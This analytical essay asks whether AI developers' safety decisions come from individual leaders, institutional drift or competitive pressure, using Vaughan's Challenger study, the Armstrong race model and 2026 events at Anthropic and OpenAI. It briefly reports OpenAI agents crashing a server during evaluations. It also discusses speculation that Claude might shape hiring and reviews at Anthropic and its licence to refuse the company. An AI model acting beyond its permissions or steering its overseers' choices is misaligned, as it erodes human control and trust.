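When damage next appeared, the engineers compared it with the damage they had accepted last time, not with the original design. Each step was small and came with an analysis. Between 1977 and 1986 the standard went from conservative to very risky, though no one ever decided to lower it. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

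The warnings were real but hard to interpret. In her chapter of *NASA Cultures* (2006), Vaughan explains that a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst incidents happened in such unusual circumstances that nobody expected them to recur. Damage that occurred often enough began to look like evidence that the machine was working as predicted.

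The White House and Congress also kept NASA short of money and time, and it needed to meet its schedule to secure each year's funding. Under this pressure, the engineering culture of the Apollo years became what Vaughan calls a "culture of production", in which people valued efficiency, deadlines, hierarchy and following procedure. Following procedure contributed to the danger, because the staff had obeyed every rule and were therefore convinced that they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

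NASA stopped flights when a problem was plainly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it never thoroughly analysed the ambiguous problems. Sheila Widnall, an aeronautics professor who later helped to investigate the loss of a second shuttle, described how an organisation that puts safety first can slide from having to prove that a flight is safe to having to prove that it isn't. The Thiokol engineers faced this reversed burden of proof on the night before the launch, when they were worried about the cold but didn't have enough data to win the argument.

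The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance job. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, recalls that the last paragraph of her 1996 book predicted another accident because the causes of the Challenger accident were still in place. The same pattern continued even though the people had changed. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the Columbia investigation, took from her testimony that replacing people at NASA without changing the organisation would lead to the same outcome.

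This is impressive evidence, but slightly weaker than it looks. An experimental spacecraft that keeps flying will probably crash again sooner or later under almost any management, and Vaughan's prediction gave no date. The investigators' agreement with her also wasn't independent. Gehman read her book two weeks after the accident, and she later wrote a chapter of the official report. Some of the board's Air Force staff, whose military background had taught them to believe in individual leadership, at first leaned towards psychological explanations, and she argued with them at length.

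The story can also be read as one about individuals. Some saw the danger and said so, and a more stubborn manager at Thiokol might have saved seven lives that night. Vaughan's evidence doesn't rule this out, but it suggests that such a manager would have been needed on every cold night, whereas a rule to delay the launch when in doubt would have worked whoever was on duty.

Shortly before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided to resume its evaluations after its agents had crashed a server. That decision resembles one turn of this cycle. Outsiders can't tell whether the resemblance goes further, because they can't see whether staff judged the crash against their original rules or against the agents' previous odd behaviour.

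### A decision that every member rejects

Vaughan describes people who slowly came to agree on something dangerous. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how an organisation can also reach a decision that every member disagrees with at the time.

Suppose a committee of three has to decide whether to release a model. The company's rule is to release it if, and only if, its misuse safeguards, the security of its weights and the monitoring of its users are all good enough. Each member has doubts about one of these conditions.

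| | Safeguards good enough? | Weights secure enough? | Monitoring good enough? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each safety question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the rule |

If the committee votes on the three safety questions and then applies the rule, it releases a model that all three members think it should hold back. If it votes directly on the release, it unanimously holds the model back but has no official reason to, because a majority approved every item on the list.

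In 2002 List and Pettit proved that a group can't always reach complete and consistent judgements if its procedure accepts any consistent views its members may have, counts the members equally, and settles every question in the same way, by the votes on that question alone. To guarantee such judgements, the group must give up one of those conditions. It might, for example, let its answers to earlier questions determine its answer to a later one, regardless of how members would vote on the later question. List and Pettit conclude that a group that forms judgements and aims in this way, and acts on them consistently, is an agent in its own right.

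The members' votes and the procedure determine everything such an agent does, which is consistent with Weber's point that only people act. But someone who interviewed all three members about the release would have predicted the wrong decision. Knowing only that they vote item by item, and how the vote on each item was likely to go, would have been enough to predict the right one. A large developer that asks separate teams to approve separate parts of a release is using something like the item-by-item procedure, perhaps without having thought about it.

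The result does not support the idea that groups lean towards power. Under a rule that halted training if three separate alarms were all judged serious, the same arithmetic could stop a project that every member wanted to continue. Any lean has to come from the choice of rule, including its default when people are in doubt. Members can also change the procedure once someone shows them the table, as people can change most things in this account once they notice them.

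### Who stays, and what they come to believe

Selection through hiring, promotion and departures is the simplest mechanism that could tilt a company toward risky releases. If people who object to such releases leave faster than their colleagues, the remaining staff will be less inclined to object, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Differences in who leaves can have a large effect on the makeup of a company's staff. Suppose 30% of the people a company hires would oppose a risky release. Each year, 30% of these objectors leave because they are tired of losing arguments, while 10% of the other employees leave for ordinary reasons. Even if the company fires no one and keeps hiring the same mixture, the objectors' share of staff will settle at one in eight, without anyone planning it. At that point they make up 30% of both leavers and new hires, so their share stays constant.

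Ruthenis cites the departures of safety researchers from OpenAI, and more recently Anthropic, as evidence of selection. But staff turnover is high throughout the AI industry and has been higher than usual at OpenAI in every kind of job. Showing selection would require comparing how fast objectors and other employees leave, using personnel records that the companies don't publish.

Selection also works on managers, since people who want power tend to seek the jobs that carry it. The strongest version of the argument applies selection to whole companies. Ruthenis suspects that a developer that didn't put power first would soon stop being a leading developer, so the only leading developers left to observe are those that do.

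People who stay may also change. Someone who joins a developer to make AI safer, and later helps release a model they would once have called reckless, has to explain that to themselves. They have good explanations available, such as that a less careful company would have released something worse, or that the revenue pays for safety research. Each may be true on a given occasion. Ruthenis finds it suspicious that someone can always find an explanation that makes the company's actions responsible, whatever it has done.

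One such chain of reasoning is almost inherent to the industry. A person who fears a careless race to build powerful AI concludes that careful people need influence over it, that influence requires a leading company, and that a leading company has to race. Someone who accepts this can see rewriting a safety policy as a regrettable adjustment but not consider leaving the race. Ordinary social habits make such changes easier to accept, because people defer to those in charge, notice that their colleagues seem untroubled, and find each step only slightly worse than the last.

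The sociologist Philip Selznick described a gentler form of the same change in 1957. *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory* (Scott, 1987) quotes his distinction between an organisation that is a disposable tool and one that its members have come to value for itself, so that keeping it going becomes an end. This might explain a drift towards power better than Land's monster does. Employees who love their company and think the world needs it will protect its money, standing and lead. They will feel they are being loyal to the mission, even though their behaviour will look much like power-seeking to outsiders.

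Self-justification is hard to use as evidence, however, because people also give good reasons for decisions that really are good.

### Does Claude partly run Anthropic?

In 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts online as roon extended this account to the AI model itself. roon described Anthropic as an organisation that "loves and worships claude", studies and builds it, and is to a significant extent run by it. roon thought the same was partly true of other developers, including OpenAI, but most true of Anthropic. roon guessed that Claude would eventually help screen job applicants for cultural fit and write performance reviews, and so begin to select and shape the people around it. roon meant the post as a warning about relying on a single mind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows the model to act as a conscientious objector and refuse Anthropic itself, and roon took this as a sign that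 the company was making Claude its highest moral authority.

Staff at Anthropic rejected the description. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, wrote that roon's examples reflected concern rather than worship. She said the concern was about how traits trained into a model spread to the rest of its behaviour, and what might follow from training it to see itself as a mere tool. A colleague who posts as jeremy said that Claude was not running the company and that nobody there saw it as a supreme moral authority. He pointed out that monasteries don't employ a department to catch God lying. He saw letting a model object as part of treating it as capable of moral reasoning, not as making it the judge of what is good.

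roon admitted to some poetic licence but held to the view that Anthropic was setting Claude up as an ultimate arbiter. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, called the original post fairly accurate and found the way Anthropic relates to Claude scary.

roon works for a competitor, and the part about hiring and reviews was a guess about the future. jeremy's flat denial is that of an insider with an obvious interest. Neither side offered a list of decisions that Claude makes or strongly influences at Anthropic, and such a list would settle much more than the argument about worship.

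If roon's guess came true, selection would work faster and more uniformly than it does now. Copies of one model would tend to choose more similar applicants than a thousand interviewers with different tastes would, and the new hires would then train the next model. This could happen without any leader intending it. But Anthropic can retrain Claude, or stop using it for hiring, far more easily than it can change the tastes of a thousand employees. Leaders might therefore find a company partly run by its own model unusually easy to redirect, provided they notice what the model has been selecting for and still trust their own judgement over the model's.

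### Could anything count against it?

Critics can reasonably complain that this account fits whatever happens. If Anthropic drops a safeguard, proponents can say that power prevailed, and if it keeps one, they can say that the safeguard required little sacrifice or helped recruitment. When Ruthenis considered how the Pentagon dispute might end, he thought Anthropic would probably give in, either openly, under legal compulsion or so gradually that nobody noticed. He also allowed that it might refuse and the government might destroy it, and he counted this as the same process of "adjust or be discarded" that he sees among employees. Because the account fits both outcomes, it predicts little about the dispute.

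The reply is that the theory can be falsified. A developer would disprove it by giving up a large amount of money, time or political favour for safety, getting nothing comparable in return, and remaining a leading developer. Ruthenis named the only such case he could think of and asked his readers for more, which people seldom do when defending an unfalsifiable belief.

That reply works only if somebody defines "large" and "comparable" beforehand. Reputation, recruits and the trust of regulators are all forms of power, so a determined supporter can find a hidden gain in any sacrifice. Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 shows the difficulty. A supporter can say that losing six weeks did little harm, or that the delay reassured new shareholders. The delay would have tested the supporter's view if they had said in October that Anthropic would never give up more than a month. Support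 for legislation needs similar care. Backing a law that would bind a developer to its own voluntary promises looks like a sacrifice, but the developer risks little while the bill has no chance of passing, so its behaviour is better evidence when the votes are close.

Sarkar and Faik suggest ways to find out in advance which priorities govern a company, such as checking whether its documents mention return on investment or fairness more often, or examining who has the right to make decisions. The word counts would be nearly useless if, as Ruthenis expects, the documents are full of sincere talk about safety. Examining decision rights is more promising, because it shows who can stop a release when stopping it would be expensive.

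Another objection is that Ruthenis's claim applies equally to good intentions at any powerful organisation. He could accept this, since a forecaster who knows nothing else about a developer may do well to assume it will behave as powerful organisations usually do. But that assumption is the same for every developer, so it can't explain why one accepts a limit that another refuses in the same month. If such differences are common and follow the known beliefs of the people in charge, the humanist account will predict them better, even if Ruthenis's model does well on average.

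Vaughan's version is narrower and easier to test. It implies that a developer will stop work when a danger is obvious to everyone but continue when it is ambiguous, and that its staff will judge each new anomaly against the last one they accepted. Both patterns should persist after the managers change, unless the company changes who bears the burden of proof. An outside evaluator with access to a developer's incident records could check these predictions. If a company repeatedly halted work over unclear warnings, under several different managers and with a deadline close, that would be strong evidence against Vaughan's version.

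## Pressure from rivals, investors and governments

NASA's engineers came to accept damaged seals partly because the White House and Congress kept the agency short of money and time. The competitive-pressure account attributes AI developers' safety decisions mostly to outside forces like these. If it is right, a cautious chief executive and a reckless one running the same company would soon release much the same models on much the same dates. A company that slowed down would lose customers to rivals and then its funding, and a government can overrule whoever is in charge.

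### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument about rivals into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, with every value from 0 to a maximum, µ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

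A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ determines how much talent matters compared with cutting corners on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, interprets µ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When µ is small, a mediocre team can win by neglecting safety.

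Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both begin with complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 to it. It also takes on a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

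As both teams become less careful, winning is worth less to them, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At s = 0.5, an extra percentage point in the chance of winning adds only 0.005 to a team's expected payoff. The team loses exactly that much by cutting safety to get it, so both teams stop there. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed safe.

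For n teams in the same state of ignorance, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), capped at 1. When µ equals e, five teams settle at 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Each team expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

The calculation changes when every team knows every team's capability. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, its rival has 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The leader can then choose a safety level of up to 0.6 without giving the rival a reason to overtake it. To get ahead, the rival would have to lower its own safety below 0.3, leaving it with less than a 30% chance of success. That is worth less to the rival than a 60% chance that the leader succeeds, even though it values the leader's success half as much as its own. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to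 a maximum of 1.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster, with µ = 1 except in the last row:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
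| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More information about capabilities increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and so will a leader that knows its rival is close. This is a problem for proposals to have outside evaluators publish what each developer's AI systems can do. But the model covers only knowledge of capability, and evaluators can also show rivals that a company is being careful, which might make them less willing to take risks themselves. Adding more teams usually increases the danger too, except when talent matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, a weak team that takes large risks is unlikely to win against many competitors.

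People could change some of these quantities by agreement. They could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and reduce the number of teams by merging them. They could also agree to a higher level of safety than the equilibrium. They have less control over what teams know about each other, and very little over µ, which depends mainly on the technology. Funders could, however, favour research where carelessness brings little advantage.

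In the race model, safety depends more on people's beliefs than supporters of the competitive-pressure account tend to notice, because enmity is an attitude. When enmity is zero (e = 0), every team chooses complete safety, however many rivals it has. Amodei's view that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first is enmity in this sense, and others could try to persuade him to hold it more or less strongly.

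The teams in this model also choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level on safety can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown. When the danger is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so two identical firms under identical pressure might do either, depending on what each expects of the other. A chief executive's public promise could matter in that case because it could change what the other firm expects. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but doesn't rule out a race.

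*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a race is harmful because it leaves less time for safety research. If companies move quickly from one level of capability to the next, researchers have fewer months to study the systems at each level, so they will know less when the next one arrives.

### Pressure and selection

In the race model, every team stays in the race and changes its behavior. Ruthenis suspects that selection operates among developers. Selection could leave only careless companies in the lead without anyone changing their mind.

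*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position in the race, choosing unsafe development more often when they were behind. Their appetite for risk alone didn't explain the results. The head of an AI company would be expected to behave the same way under pressure, but the participants had no safety team or board to deal with.

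Studying selection among developers requires a different kind of model. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race with many steps in which precautions cost money and take time. A developer that skips them moves faster but may suffer a disaster. A later version, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), includes developers that always take precautions, developers that never do, and a chance that outsiders find out that a developer skipped them and refuse to buy its product.

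Suppose a careless developer works 50% faster than a careful one and would otherwise win every race between them. If a disaster ruins it in 30% of races, and buyers discover its carelessness and abandon it in another 20%, the careful developer will win half the time. If both risks are halved, the careful developer will win only a quarter of the time. Selection can therefore favour care, provided that careless companies bear the consequences of their own accidents. A disaster large enough to ruin every company removes the careful ones too, so selection no longer favours care.

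*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) claims that those willing to abandon safety may be the first to reach superintelligence. That is possible, but competition has eliminated few leading companies so far. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as having been neck and neck since 2023. If the leading companies rarely fail, anything they have in common is more likely to result from pressure than from selection.

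The two explanations call for different remedies. A leader who cuts corners only because rivals do would probably stop if they all agreed to stop. Anthropic, for example, gave its rivals' progress as a reason for removing the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under selection, an agreement among today's leading companies would help only until a company outside the agreement overtook them. Persuading one chief executive would achieve even less, since that company might just lose its lead.

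### What investors can do to a cautious company

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic disclosed its training delay and warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Tech Trenches quotes another of the company's warnings, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

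Anthropic was more specific in an earlier draft, where it told investors that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Zvi reads the public version as saying that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators regardless of what others do, but will carry out the rest of its proposed slowdown only if the whole industry does. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if its AI doesn't learn to improve itself.

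These passages are weaker evidence than they look, because a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to mention anything that could go wrong. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic thought safety might cost it money and said so, but it had delayed the training anyway.

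The founders can outvote the new shareholders, so Anthropic's spending commitments constrain it more than those shareholders do. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within a year. At the third quarter's rate, annual revenue would be about $68 billion.

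Anthropic could still survive a pause of a few months. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it owes over the next year. The November listing and a private sale of shares together raised roughly $107 billion. A pause of several years would probably bankrupt it, because the $131.8 billion is only about 15% of its total commitments.

Investors haven't visibly punished caution so far. They paid $83 a share after the delay and more than 90 pages of risks had been disclosed to them, and the shares closed their first day at $97.17. On 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay publicly, the shares rose by about 7%. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy Anthropic's shares that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the announcement. Investors may also have approved of this delay because stronger protection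 for the weights protects what they had just bought. Holding back a finished model that customers were waiting for would be a harder test of investors' tolerance for caution. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* already advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit sales.

### The withdrawal order of June 2026

The clearest case of outside pressure came from the US government. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic must get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes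 that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Late that night Anthropic switched off both models for everybody.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). MeriTalk reports that Anthropic objected to the lack of details and understood the concern to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The department later lifted the restrictions, but Fox Business could not establish why (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

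The competitive-pressure account is right about the company's withdrawal of the models. Any chief executive would almost certainly have taken them offline that weekend. A prediction based on Amodei's beliefs would have been wrong, since he had just released one of the models and disagreed with the order.

Individuals may still have mattered. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the Commerce Department's order an unprecedented use of export-control law, so no established routine in the department required it. Some official had to think of using the law this way, and another Commerce Secretary might have refused to sign. Explaining Anthropic's decision by government pressure therefore leaves the officials' own decision unexplained.

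Government pressure doesn't always push in the same direction either. Three months after the order, Trump rejected Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over limits the company wanted to keep. An outsider who knew only that the government was pressing a developer couldn't have predicted whether the developer would become more or less cautious.

The order probably affected other developers too. That month the president had set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government their models before release. Kessler, an export-control official, told members of Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the scheme, S&P Global reports. A developer that now joins may call its decision voluntary, and outsiders who don't know about Kessler's remarks might believe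 it.

### How much room pressure leaves

Companies under strong commercial pressure can still plan for the long term. Amazon and Facebook, for example, spent years on projects that looked wasteful at the time. Safety work can be an investment of this kind. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that business customers want models they can easily control and understand. A commenter on the race model in *AI arms race* suggests that a team may need some safety just to make its AI work in the real world. If so, the model is too pessimistic about early precautions, because it treats every precaution as a disadvantage to the team that takes it.

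A chief executive's foresight helps mainly with benefits that the company can collect. Even a far-sighted chief executive tends to have unusual vision about one or two things and to follow ordinary incentives on the rest. Research that makes everyone slightly safer earns its funder very little, so a company under pressure is likely to neglect it while spending freely on safeguards that customers and regulators notice. Anthropic said that in a sample week in July it gave safety 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development. A breakdown of that 6% by who benefits would be a good test of this prediction.

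Incentives can also change suddenly. After the Hugging Face break-in, every developer had stronger commercial reasons to invest in security, because customers had seen what could go wrong. A supporter of the competitive-pressure account can therefore explain much of the caution at OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn without assuming that anyone's views had changed.

A more serious difficulty for the competitive-pressure account is that a leading company has room to slow down. In the race model, when everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader that doubles its lead can double its safety, up to the maximum. In reality the lead is short. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei calls his six-week delay substantial because the top American companies are often only a few months apart, with Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A six-week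 delay uses up half of a three-month lead unless rivals slow down too. Within those three months, the leading company's leaders' beliefs can decide what it does. The competitive-pressure account can then claim only that no developer will choose a delay longer than its lead, which outsiders could check.

Companies under similar pressure also behave differently. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially to sell shares. By the end of September, Altman had signalled that OpenAI wouldn't go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic listed in November. Supporters of the account can answer that the pressure was not really the same. OpenAI had just held back a model after poor safety results and had been through the Hugging Face break-in that summer, so it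 might have found investors harder to reassure.

That may well be true, but supporters have to specify, before the companies act, which pressures count, such as how many months each company's cash will last and how many months ahead of its rivals it is. They then have to predict that two companies with similar figures will make the same choice.

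## Whether the accounts really conflict, and how prediction can test them

All three accounts can be true of the same decision. For example, a hypothetical developer plans to release a new model on 1 March. In February a tester finds that some users can get around the model's safeguards through conversation, and he asks for a six-week delay. A rival plans to release a similar model on 11 March, and the sales team has promised the company's biggest customer access in March. The company releases models on schedule unless somebody shows that they are dangerous. The chief executive reads the tester's memo, finds it worrying but inconclusive, and releases the model on time.

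A humanist can explain this by how the chief executive interpreted the memo, a believer in emergent institutions can explain it by the rule, and a believer in competitive pressure can explain it by the rival and the customer. So far these explanations are compatible. Philosophers and sociologists have studied when explanations like these compete, and their work narrows the dispute considerably.

### "Why this rather than that?"

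In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel argued that anyone who asks why something happened wants to know why it happened rather than some alternative, which they often leave unstated. *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* retells his example, an apocryphal story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why he robbed at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, corner shops.

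"Why did the company release its model on 1 March?" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean "why on 1 March rather than in mid-April?", and the promise to the customer may be a good answer to that. It could also mean "why did this company release its model when another company with similar test results held back?" The promise can't explain this if the other company had made one too, but a difference between the two chief executives might. Some of the conflict between the accounts therefore disappears, because a biographer of the chief executive and an economist who studies the industry may be answering different questions.

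Another of Garfinkel's examples is a bigger problem for the humanist account. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger, 2015) explains that the quality of Mary's exam doesn't fully account for her grade. She got the A because her exam was the best, and only one student would have got an A even if ten had written original and thoughtful exams.

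Suppose the managers of the invented company will accept only one delayed release a year. Five safety teams each ask for a delay, and the team with the most persuasive memo gets it. Its members will remember, correctly, that they changed the chief executive's mind. But if they had written a worse memo, another team would have got the delay. The memos affect which release is delayed, but not how many are, because the managers have already limited the number. Insiders' stories about arguments they won are therefore weak evidence that argument makes a developer more cautious overall, unless the number of delays also rises.

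Haslanger also separates a position from the person who occupies it. She imagines an equally talented couple, Larry and Lisa, who have a baby in a place without affordable childcare, where women earn on average 75% of what men earn. Lisa gives up her job because she wants what is best for her family. That is her real motive, but a neighbour with a very different personality and upbringing might well do the same in her position. Similarly, a chief executive may have excellent reasons for releasing on time, and anyone else in the job may have much the same reasons.

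Haslanger borrows a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske to show that the two kinds of explanation needn't compete. A *triggering* cause makes something happen now, and a *structuring* cause explains why that trigger has the result it does. When the Queen enters a room and Clyde stands up, her entrance is the trigger. The etiquette between monarch and subject explains why he stands instead of clapping. At the invented company, the chief executive's signature triggered the release, and the rule about proof explains why an inconclusive memo led to a release instead of a delay.

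### Somebody else would have done it

The *program explanation*, described by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, suits the institutional account well. It identifies a condition which ensures that some cause will produce the event, without identifying that cause. *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023) illustrates it with a forest fire after a long drought. The drought didn't light the fire, but it made the forest so dry that if one spark hadn't started a fire, another would have.

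*In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit, 1992) questioned the common assumption that a more detailed explanation is always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their example of a rise in crime after a rise in unemployment. A researcher could list the people who lost their jobs and turned to crime. Readers would learn from the list who committed the crimes, but they would need the broader explanation, that unemployment rose, to learn that other people would probably have turned to crime if these people had found work. Critics replied that which explanation is more interesting depends on the reader's purpose.

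The rival's launch date is a program explanation of the invented release only if someone else would have released the model had the chief executive refused. The directors might have overruled her, for example, or found a successor by the middle of March. If they would have backed her refusal, the launch date was only one of the things she weighed, and her own judgement decided the matter. Asking how strong the pressure felt to her can't settle which is true.

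Jackson and Pettit thought that individuals are free to act against the pressures on them, but that they often make little difference to history. These views are compatible, because the chief executive may have been entirely free to refuse even if her refusal would have changed nothing. The institutional account therefore doesn't deny anyone's freedom to choose, and a leader's sincere feeling of having chosen freely isn't evidence against it.

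List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, turned this into a criterion. Researchers need an explanation above the level of individuals when a pattern would survive changes in the individuals involved. One of their examples is the Copenhagen climate summit, whose failure they attribute partly to the large number of parties and the lack of a common interest. They suggest it would have failed even with somewhat different delegates. The same reasoning applies to a developer that would release on schedule under a wide range of possible chief executives. The accounts disagree about how wide that range is, and the criterion doesn't settle that question.

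Program explanations can also be too thin. *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* objects that Jackson and Pettit say almost nothing about real organisations, and offers Southwest Airlines as a contrast. The airline had to cancel thousands of flights in December 2022, which may have cost a billion dollars. Insiders and unions had complained for years that its scheduling software was inadequate, but executives who had to report revenue every quarter put off the expensive replacement. This account explains much more than "conditions were ripe", because it identifies what in the company made a collapse likely.

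### Coleman's diagram

The sociologist James Coleman drew a diagram to show what such an explanation has to contain. Ylikoski, in *Social Mechanisms*, explains it with a government job-training programme and a later fall in youth unemployment. One arrow runs directly from the programme to the fall. Coleman thought that nobody should trust that arrow until they could fill in a longer route through individuals, which has three steps:

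1. The situation changes what people believe, want or can do. At the invented company, the rival's launch date makes the sales team nervous, and the tester realises that a vague warning will be unwelcome.
2. People act on those beliefs, wants and opportunities. The tester words his memo cautiously, and the chief executive decides that it proves too little.
3. Many actions combine into a social result. The release procedure turns one memo, several teams' approvals and a signature into a released model.

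Coleman thought social scientists understood the third step least, and its results can be surprising. In Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, residents can end up in a highly segregated neighbourhood without any of them wanting it, because each move changes everyone else's surroundings. The committee that List and Pettit describe, which approves a release that all its members oppose, goes wrong at the same step.

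Critics say that users of the diagram reduce society to individuals. Ylikoski thinks this is mostly a misreading, since facts about social structure are essential to the first and third steps. Coleman demanded only that people show how a structure has its effects through what individuals think and do.

This is a fair demand to make of the institutional account. Ylikoski warns that people often name an effect, such as the "invisible hand", and believe they have described the mechanism, when several different mechanisms might produce it. Ruthenis's "Pythian" tendency is only a name until someone specifies the steps behind it. Objectors may be leaving, the remaining staff may be rationalizing, or the burden of proof may lie on the wrong side. The humanist account needs the third step as well, because a chief executive's change of heart still requires some procedure to turn it into a later release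 date.

### Changing one thing at a time

The philosopher James Woodward proposed that one thing causes another if changing the first, without disturbing anything else, would change the second. This test applies equally to people and structures. Ylikoski concludes from this in *Micro, Macro, and Mechanisms* that an explanation can leave out anything that makes no difference to the outcome, whether a person, a rule or a market.

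Imagine running the invented company's February again four times, with one change each time. In their pure forms, the accounts predict:

| The only change | Humanist | Emergent-institution | Competitive-pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more cautious chief executive takes over | Delay | Release | Release |
| Someone convinces the same chief executive that the flaw is dangerous | Delay | Release | Release |
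| A model now goes out only if somebody shows that it is safe | Release, because she still thinks the risk acceptable and waives the rule | Delay, as long as the new rule holds | Release |
| The rival and the customer agree to wait until May | Release, unless this changes her mind | Release | Delay |

Hardly anyone holds an account in its pure form, and a more careful table would give probabilities. All sides can agree that people do everything the company does, that its rules shape what they believe, and that rivals matter. They still disagree about the table's first two rows, which cover whether replacing or persuading people would change the outcome. The answer may also be a matter of degree. A more cautious chief executive might be able to win a delay of six weeks but not a year, or win one delay and then lose her job.

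Real changes rarely isolate one cause the way Woodward's interventions do. A new chief executive often arrives after a crisis, along with new directors and new money, and then nobody can say which of them made the company more careful. Nobody can rerun past events to find out, either. The next best test is to ask supporters of each account to predict future cases and record how often they are right.

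### Rules for a fair test

Supporters of each account have to write down their predictions before the event, because afterwards they can make almost any account fit the outcome, as happened in the arguments over Anthropic's training delay.

The prediction also has to rule something out. "The company will not hold back a finished model for more than a month before the end of next year" could turn out to be wrong, whereas "The company will balance safety against growth" fits anything the company does. Adding a probability is better still, because if the event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance was further off than one who gave it 40%.

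Finally, the account has to predict better than a base rate, meaning a forecast that uses only how often such things have happened before. Anyone who predicts each month that a given developer won't replace its chief executive will nearly always be right, even if they don't understand why developers replace chief executives.

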